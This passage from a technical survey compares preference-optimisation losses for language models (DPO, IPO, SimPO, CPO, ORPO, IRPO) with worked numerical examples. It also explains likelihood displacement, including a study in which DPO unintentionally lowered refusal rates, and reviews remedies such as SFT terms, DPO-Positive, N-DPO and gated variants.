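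*SimPO* justifies its score on the grounds that, unlike DPO's, it matches the likelihood that governs generation. But the score matches that likelihood only per token, not over the whole response. In the worked pair, SimPO's score is higher for the chosen response, even though a policy that samples its answers is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the exact text of the rejected one.

### Why a score that favours short text can produce long text

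Training on the raw score often makes answers longer, although one might expect it to make them shorter, probably because of the weight that each pair receives. With a logistic loss and a beta of 0.1, the worked pair has a scaled margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73. If the judge had preferred the short response, the weight would be 0.27. In longer texts, a hundred extra tokens at −1.2 each shift the scaled margin by 12, so the weight is almost one when the longer response is preferred and almost zero when it is not. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was better. DPO avoids this at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5.

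When Zhao and colleagues trained a summarisation model directly on human-labelled pairs, its summaries kept getting longer. Those from the checkpoint they selected averaged 41 words, against 24 for the SFT model. They suspected the cause was training on text written by other models. Training on the model's own samples converged, but still at about 38 words.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because it tests the same method with and without length normalisation. On AlpacaEval 2, answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model averaged 3,297 characters without normalisation and 1,635 with it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 2,240 and 1,721. Each version was tuned separately, so the scale of the score also differed.

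The raw score does less harm when both responses have similar lengths. This is usually the case in machine translation, the task for which Xu and colleagues designed CPO, because both responses translate the same sentence.

### Four loss shapes

Let $\Delta$ be the margin in any of the four scores. The direct methods then use one of these losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hinge:}\quad & \max(0,\;\delta-\Delta)\\
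\text{logistic:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\\
\text{logistic with a target margin:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)\\
\text{squared:}\quad & \Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The hinge loss falls at a constant rate as the margin grows, and is zero once the margin reaches $\delta$. SLiC-HF sets $\delta$ to 1, so the worked pair, with a raw margin of −10, has a loss of 11. RRHF sets $\delta$ to zero, and the pair's loss is zero because the chosen response already has the higher per-token score. A tie would also have zero loss. Yuan and colleagues left a positive $\delta$ out of RRHF because results were good without one and tuning it took time.

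DPO, CPO and ORPO use the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. SimPO subtracts a target $\gamma$ from the scaled margin before applying the same loss. With a beta of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1, both within the range that Jang and colleagues searched, the worked pair's scaled margin is 0.5, short of the target, and the loss is 0.97. Training on the pair continues even after it reaches the target, where its weight is 0.5, the same as for a tie under the ordinary logistic loss. In SimPO, beta only sets the scale of the score, since there is no reference model to stay close to.

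IPO's squared loss penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the target margin is 1, so training would pull the worked pair's log-ratio margin down from 2. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the motivation for IPO was that when judges are almost unanimous, DPO fits the labels in a way that weakens the KL penalty.

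The losses differ most clearly in which margin minimizes them when many judges vote on the same pair. The next table gives that margin for each loss, with $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 and $\tau$ set to 0.5.

| Loss | 73% prefer A | 99% prefer A | All prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Logistic | 1.0 | 4.6 | No finite best margin |
| Logistic with a target margin | 1.6 | 5.6 | No finite best margin |
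| Squared | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1 |

Only the plain logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry rewards. The hinge loss is minimized at the same margin $\delta$ whether a narrow or an overwhelming majority prefers one response. RRHF sets $\delta$ to zero, so if the preference labels for a pair disagree at all, giving both responses equal scores minimizes the loss.

IPO's finite target limits how far training can correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss as a requirement that the policy's raw margin exceed the reference model's by exactly $1/(2\tau)$. In the worked pair the reference margin is −12, so even a perfect fit leaves the rejected response more likely unless $\tau$ is below about 0.042. *Preference as Reward* adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

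### SFT terms and the reference model

Methods without a reference model need something else to keep the text coherent, and most add an SFT term. They differ in which response this term uses and how heavily they weight it.

| Method | Score | Loss | Reference model | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Per token | Hinge, δ = 0 | No | Best-ranked response |
| SLiC-HF | Raw | Hinge, δ > 0 | No | SFT example or best-ranked sample |
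| DPO | Log-ratio | Logistic | Yes | None |
| IPO | Log-ratio | Squared | Yes | None |
| CPO | Raw | Logistic | No | Chosen response |
| ORPO | Log-odds | Logistic | No | Chosen response |
| SimPO | Per token | Logistic with fixed target | No | None |
| IRPO | Raw or per token | Logistic with learned target | No, but a discriminator | None |

In RRHF, which can rank several responses at once, the SFT term has the same weight as the ranking loss. Yuan and colleagues got worse results when they multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and by 100. ORPO relies on SFT even more. It replaces separate SFT and preference training with a single stage, and its preference term had a weight of only 0.1 to 0.25 in the main runs. CPO's SFT term comes from constraining the KL divergence from the policy that produced the chosen responses to the policy in training. That divergence equals the usual SFT loss plus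 a constant.

SLiC-HF's term can use a response from outside the preference pair, either an example from the SFT data or the best of several samples from the SFT model. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between the two. Jang and colleagues applied the term to the chosen response when they compared SLiC-HF with other methods, so their results are for a slightly different method.

Saving memory is a weak reason for dropping the reference model. Xu and colleagues object that DPO doubles memory use and processing time because it has to hold and run two models. But *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO if developers run the reference model separately, as described earlier.

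### Which scores are rewards?

Calling a score a reward implies that the trained policy maximizes the score minus some penalty, and that minimizing the loss recovers the score from the labels. Both hold for DPO under the conditions given earlier.

The raw log-likelihood also has an objective behind it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses:

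$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)+\alpha H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The best policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, so the reward is $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, that term cancels in the margin between the chosen and rejected rewards, which leaves CPO's preference loss with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Xu and colleagues derive the same loss from DPO by using a uniform reference model, which assigns every response the same probability.

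In the small case with responses A, B and C, rewards of (1, 0, 0) and an $\alpha$ of 1 give a best policy of about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), compared with (0.73, 0.16, 0.11) for the KL-penalised problem. B and C are equally likely because the objective doesn't include the reference model's preference for B. With real text, a uniform reference model would produce strings of random tokens, so the objective contains no information about which responses are readable.

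Çağatan and Akgün tested how such an objective works in reinforcement learning. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts, using an entropy bonus divided by response length. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point, even at low learning rates. Its score from the reward model rose while its summaries got worse. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low learning rate, but about as much as it did without the entropy bonus. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes could be chance, but the results suggest that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a reference model when the policy is free to explore.

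CPO's raw score is therefore a reward for a real but unattractive objective. Its SFT term makes training more practical but moves the solution away from that objective's optimum. Xu and colleagues offer another justification by proving that if the reference model were already the ideal policy that produces the chosen responses, CPO's preference loss would be an upper bound on DPO's, up to a constant. But lowering an upper bound on DPO's loss doesn't necessarily lower the loss itself, and training couldn't improve on a reference model that was already ideal.

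The per-token score does not follow from the standard entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge this and present SimPO's length normalisation and target margin as practical additions. The normalisation can nevertheless be justified with the length-adjusted bonus from their reinforcement learning runs, where the policy maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability equal to a common constant gives

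$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{m}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)+\text{constant}$$

This is SimPO's score plus $\alpha/m$. With $\alpha$ at 2.5, the extra term is 0.25 for a ten-token response and about 0.01 for a 200-token one, so for answers of ordinary length the reward is almost equal to the per-token score.

SimPO's target margin is harder to justify. When 73% of judges prefer A and $\gamma$ is 1, the best margin is 1.6, which corresponds to 84% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The modified formula also isn't a consistent model of preferences. Two responses with equal scores would each beat the other 27% of the time, leaving 46% unexplained unless judges can declare ties. SimPO's scores can rank responses, but the margins overstate how strong the preferences are. Çağatan and Akgün therefore overstate their result when they title the section that derives it "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL".

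The hinge loss makes RRHF and SLiC-HF methods for ranking responses, whichever score they use. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless proposed, before DPO appeared, that the trained model could serve as a reward model, but they tested only its ranking. The trained model agreed with the labels on 61.75% of pairs, compared with 45.13% for the untrained model and 68.49% for the reward model that had ranked its training data. The gain over the untrained model doesn't show whether the margins between scores are the right size.

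ORPO's log-odds are not derived from a KL or entropy objective. For any score that rises with the response's own probability, one can construct a penalty that makes that score the exact reward, so the existence of an objective is weak support for a score. The support depends on whether the penalty is desirable, and Hong and colleagues do not propose a penalty. ORPO is best understood as SFT with a ranking term.

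IPO has a sound objective but a different reward. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the general problem:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of competing responses and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. If $\Psi$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, it turns Bradley-Terry probabilities back into reward differences, and the problem becomes the one DPO solves. IPO leaves the probabilities as they are, so a response's reward is its win rate against $\mu$.

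A win rate is defined even where the Bradley-Terry model fails. In the earlier voting cycle, each of the three answers beats one rival and loses to the other by the same two-thirds majority. Against an even mix of the three, each has a win rate of one half, so IPO would leave the reference model's probabilities unchanged. The disadvantage is that an answer's reward depends on the answers it is compared with, so a mediocre answer earns a high reward if the dataset pairs it with terrible ones.

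### When the reference model is poor

A KL penalty is less useful when the reference model is itself bad, because it then discourages improvement. Jang and colleagues propose to measure the penalty from the "winning policy" $\pi_w$, meaning whatever process generated the chosen responses. For Olmo 3's data, $\pi_w$ would be the larger of the two models that wrote the responses. They also reduce the reward of text that the corresponding "losing policy" $\pi_l$ is likely to write:

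$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi_l(y\mid x)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

Solving for the reward as before gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}$$

This is DPO's implicit reward with the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ in place of the reference probability. Neither policy is available in general, but only their ratio matters, and a classifier can estimate it. Jang and colleagues train a discriminator $d(x,y)$ to give the probability that a response came from the chosen set. For an ideal discriminator, $d/(1-d)$ equals $\pi_w/\pi_l$. With $\Delta$ as the raw log-likelihood margin, the loss is then

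$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\gamma'\big),\qquad \gamma'=\beta\log\frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{d(x,y_l)}{1-d(x,y_l)}$$

This is SimPO's loss without length normalisation and with a separate target for each pair. If the discriminator gives the chosen response 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3, the target is 2.23 times beta. If it gives both the same value, the target is zero. The length-normalised version of IRPO divides each response's terms by the number of tokens in that response.

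The discriminator brings back something close to an explicit reward model, because it is a second network that learns from the labels to score individual responses. It trained alongside the policy in the Llama experiments and before it in the Mistral experiments. Even when the two train together, the discriminator affects the policy but the policy doesn't affect the discriminator, which receives only the fixed dataset and never the policy's new responses.

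Jang and colleagues prove that the new objective leads to a higher expected reward, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that $\pi_w$ favours better responses more than the reference model does, which is reasonable if the labels are good. Another is that the reference model never gives the better of two responses more probability than the worse one. This can hold for particular pairs, including the worked pair, where the better response is longer. It can't hold in general, because any usable reference model gives a sensible answer more probability than a random string of the same length.

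Random strings also reveal what the objective leaves out. Expanding its KL term turns the whole expression into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(r(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)+\beta H(\pi)$$

This is the entropy-regularised problem again, with a bonus for text that resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. A random string is extremely unlikely under both policies. The KL term penalises the string for being unlikely under $\pi_w$, but the adjustment to the reward offsets most of that penalty because the string is equally unlikely under $\pi_l$. IRPO therefore removes the reference model and learns a target margin for each pair, rather than replacing a poor reference model with a better one as its description suggests. This leaves it without an anchor, like the other methods that use likelihood alone.

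IRPO is easier to tune than SimPO because it has one fewer setting. A single run took 3.7 hours for IRPO, 1.5 for SimPO and 2.0 for DPO. Searching over all the settings that Jang and colleagues considered took 11 hours for IRPO, 27 for SimPO and 6 for DPO.

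## What training does to the probability of each response

DPO constrains only the difference between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can, and often does, become less likely as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the preference labels don't determine which ones. In one of the paper's experiments, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it comply with more of them.

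### How a margin grows while both probabilities fall

In the small case, moving from the reference probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gave a loss of 0.664 with beta at 0.1. Suppose training instead reaches (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). The log-ratio is −0.22 for A and −1.79 for B, so the difference is 1.57 and the loss is 0.618. This policy is better by DPO's measure because its loss is lower, even though A has lost a fifth of its reference probability and C, which appears in no pair, is now the most likely response.

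The odds of A over B are now 8:1. Policies that give A, B and C probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) have the same odds and therefore the same loss. Displacement also affects the rewards the model assigns. At (0.4, 0.05, 0.55), the implicit reward is −0.02 for A, −0.18 for B and +0.10 for C, so C has the highest reward even though no one has judged it.

### Why similar responses send probability elsewhere

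How the network computes probabilities determines which of these policies training reaches. Most of the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer holds one output vector for each token. The inner product of a token's output vector with the hidden state is the token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

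Let the output vectors be (2, 0.2) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C. A hidden state of about (4.03, 2.55) then gives the reference probabilities. DPO moves the hidden state along A's vector minus B's, because that direction raises A's logit fastest relative to B's. The difference is (0, 0.2), and adding it to the hidden state once has these effects, to first order:

| Response | Output vector | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
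|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | (2, 0.2) | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| B (rejected) | (2, 0) | 0 | −0.14 |
| C (in no pair) | (0, 3) | +0.60 | +0.46 |

A response gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by the current probabilities. That average is 0.14 here, so A loses probability despite its higher logit. A and B have nearly the same output vector, and the subtraction removes almost everything they share. The small difference that remains happens to point towards C. If B's vector were (−2, 0) instead, a step of the same length would change the log-probabilities of A, B and C by +0.31, −0.49 and −0.06, as intended.

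Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for single-token responses. The chosen token's probability falls faster when its output vector is more similar to the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so the difference between the vectors of two near-synonyms can point towards unrelated or even opposite words.

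### From "No" to "Yes"

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token responses. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained three open models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Label | Chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
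|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" | None notable |

Earlier explanations for the effect were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. None of these can be necessary, since the effect appears even with one prompt and one-token responses. It also appeared without the SFT stage and with IPO's loss.

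For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product and $\|H_w\|$ is the length of the vector. If $H_w$ is (3, 1), a rejected response with $H_l$ at (4, 1) has a score of 3, and one at (1, 2) has a score of −5. Higher scores predict more displacement.

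Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, training on higher-scoring subsets reduced the chosen responses' log-likelihood more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets increased it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because the hidden states of different responses usually point in similar directions and every extra token adds to the inner product. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter data.

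Their safety experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each generated two answers per prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers. A reward model broke ties, which were common because both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

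Pairs in which both responses are refusals resemble the example of preferring "No" over "Never", and training on those pairs alone lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered it. In contrast, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. This filtering has the drawback of discarding most of the data, but its success shows that the similar pairs caused the fall.

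### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, a different team from the one behind RRHF, explain the problem with gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods. One small DPO step changes the two log-likelihoods by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx k\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx k\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

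where $k$ is the product of the learning rate, beta and the pair's weight. Each change depends on both gradients through their inner product, which they call gradient entanglement. The chosen response gains only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected one loses only if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. In the worked step, the squared lengths are 0.41 for A and 0.65 for B, and the inner product is 0.51. With $k$ at 1, A changes by 0.41 − 0.51 = −0.10 and B by 0.51 − 0.65 = −0.14, as in the table.

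If the chosen response has the larger gradient, both responses can become more likely, even though training is meant to make the rejected one less likely. Yuan and colleagues saw the two probabilities rise together and fall together when training on summaries of Reddit posts. Both tended to fall because the rejected response often had the larger gradient.

Shared words are one source of large inner products. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected one has "negative" in place of "positive". Yuan and colleagues analyse such pairs, assuming that the words after the difference are at least as predictable in the chosen response. To first order, training then leaves the probabilities of the words before the difference unchanged and raises the probability of "positive". It lowers the probabilities of the words after the difference, because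 making them less likely in the rejected response also makes them less likely in the nearly identical context of the chosen one.

GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, behaved as this analysis predicts. Training made the chosen response more likely when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". The chosen response became less likely when both answers ended in "sentiment", and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the measured inner products were too small to meet the condition for a fall in probability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than the exact threshold.

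They also prove that when both responses are single tokens, the chosen one always gains probability if the hidden state is frozen and only the output vectors are trained. Such an update raises A's logit and lowers B's without affecting C's, so A's probability must rise. The worked step instead froze the output vectors and changed the hidden state. Real training changes both, so the chosen token's probability can rise or fall, and the experiments with "No" and "Never" don't contradict the proof.

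### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism comes from the softmax. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies what happens when training pushes one token's probability down. If training acts directly on the logits, a push of size $s$ raises each other token's logit by $s$ times that token's own probability, so likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update applies a downward push of size one to the fourth. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The fourth token had only 0.01 to lose, so nearly all of the first token's 0.10 gain comes from the second and third, which the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the targeted token always loses probability and the most likely other token always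 gains it. The remaining tokens usually lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and when the targeted token was already unlikely.

In a preference pair, the upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels the squeezing when it acts on the same logits, and with the same strength, as the downward push on the rejected token. This happens at the first position where the two responses differ. After that, the contexts are different, so the pushes no longer cancel in this way.

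Rejected responses written by other models are usually unlikely under the policy, so this account predicts more squeezing when training on them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in models that also process images to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still disproportionately large.

Ren and Sutherland found that every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones. They suggest that the lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely, which would also explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after DPO. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this shift in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The log-likelihood fell by 11.9 for chosen responses and 26.4 for rejected ones, while it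 rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output.

Sampling the pairs from the policy should reduce squeezing, because the rejected responses are then reasonably likely. But it does not remove the problem of similar responses. The models in the refusal experiment generated their own pairs before training, and their refusal rates still collapsed.

### When displacement is harmless

The chosen response's probability sometimes should fall. Suppose the rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so C is the best answer. With beta at 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47, so A should become less likely even though the label "A preferred to B" is correct. This situation is common when both responses come from an early version of the policy and the better one is still mediocre. But DPO gets no information about C, so it would make the same update if C were terrible.

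Displacement is also harmless when the probability moves to equivalent wording, as when it moved from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models at it. A long answer has many acceptable rewordings, and the probability of any exact text is already tiny. If a response has 200 tokens, a fall of 11.9 in its log-likelihood makes each token only about 6% less likely on average.

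The average can hide large differences between tokens, however. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10, so a few tokens account for much of the displacement. They give this as the reason DPO can improve a model's writing while making its chosen responses less likely. This is reassuring about style, but a large drop in the probability of a refusal's first word could make the model less likely to refuse.

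The risk is greatest when the chosen response is already what the model should write. Yuan and colleagues' examples are human-written solutions to mathematics problems and answers from a stronger model. In safety training, the alternatives to a refusal include the harmful answer. The chosen response's log-likelihood can't show whether displacement moved probability to better or worse responses, so the remedies below also have to be judged by what the trained models write.

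### Penalties on the chosen response and on the pair

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, as CPO and ORPO do. A later section derives such a term from pessimism about the reward. DPO-Positive, a variant from 2024, applies a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With $\Delta$ as DPO's log-ratio difference, its loss is

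$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses. Their method, N-DPO, replaces each response's probability with $\bar\pi$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and adds this term to a length-normalised DPO loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

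All three reverse DPO's ranking of the two policies in the small case. The table uses a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1 for each added term.

| Loss | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.05, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.664 | 0.618 |
| DPO with SFT term | 1.175 | 1.534 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.664 | 0.727 |
| N-DPO | 0.664 | 0.949 |

An SFT term gives the chosen response more weight than the rejected one. In the worked step, A gains when its weight is more than 1.24 times B's, but above 1.27 times, B gains too. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length, which gives a ratio of 1.26 here and always falls in the range where A gains and B loses. But A then gains just 0.006 and B loses 0.008. The difference between them grows by only a third as much as under DPO, because similar responses are hard to separate without moving something else.

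The log-likelihood of the chosen response rose consistently when Yuan and colleagues trained with CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF and SLiC-HF, all of which protect that response. An SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals on SORRY-Bench, although filtering by CHES raised refusals further. To assess general quality, Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The figures in brackets are the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

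| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

Protecting the chosen response's probability thus removed much of DPO's gain in writing quality, and the SFT term left two of the models worse than before training. One likely reason is that the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from other models and may be no better than what Llama-3.1 already writes. N-DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. It had the best win rate for all three models and lowered scores on the other tests less than DPO did.

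The same penalty was less reliable with SimPO. It lowered Llama's win rate from 26.7% to 25.5%. It raised OLMo's from 5.2% to 8.7%, but OLMo's average on the other tests fell by 4.8 points.

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward. This explanation is loose because a language model's probabilities always add up to one, whatever the training does. Their penalty restrains the total for one pair, and for long responses that total is a sum of per-token averages, not a share of probability. Their gradient analysis, which shows that the penalty acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, is more convincing. After N-DPO, the extreme negative log-ratios shrink while the rest of the distribution barely changes. The penalty would also resist useful displacement, such as the move towards C when C is the best answer.

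### Pushing less on the rejected response

Instead of protecting the chosen response, training can weaken the push on the rejected one. Two methods do this by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $g$ between zero and one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-g\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factor for every pair, either fixed or set by a schedule. Its developers were concerned about near-duplicates in the data, such as an UltraFeedback pair in which the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

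In the worked step, a factor of 0.8 changes A by +0.002 and B by −0.010. At 0.7, A gains 0.053 but B gains 0.055, so the ranking gets slightly worse. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and a smaller factor made the margin grow less for 81.7% of pairs. They therefore recommend a factor close to one. DPO-Shift outscored DPO on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions.

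Mouiche and Bahi object that a single factor treats all rejected responses alike, although the squeezing effect is worst for unlikely ones. Their Gate-DPO computes the factor for each pair as

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities or their tenth percentile. With the default settings for the mean, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.1$, the factor is 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.02 when it is 0.02. For a very unlikely rejected response, the loss is then almost $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen response's implicit reward alone, which is close to an SFT term that fades as the chosen response gains.

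The next table gives their results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. All figures are changes in log-likelihood from the SFT model. Cal-DPO is a variant that also pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
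| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, while Cal-DPO removed most of the displacement without a gate. Gating made chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The amount of displacement under DPO varied widely, and model size alone doesn't determine it. On the same human judgements, DPO lowered the chosen log-likelihood by 6.24 in one 7-billion-parameter model and by only 0.06 in another.

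There is little evidence that Gate-DPO improves the responses themselves. Judge models chose the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not run AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They consider a family of penalties of the form

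$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$. They show that DPO's loss doesn't change if the sum covers only the responses in the dataset. The loss is therefore the same under a proper penalty as under one that leaves C unconstrained.

Under that incomplete penalty, displacement is optimal. The function $t\log t$ has its minimum at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, so the penalty on A and B is lowest when each has 37% of its reference probability. If C's reward is at least as high as theirs, the best policy gives A a probability of at most 0.18, down from 0.5. Pipano and colleagues conclude that $f$ should have its minimum at one or above. They choose $f(t)=\frac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at one, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. Its score for a response is

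$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t},\qquad t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

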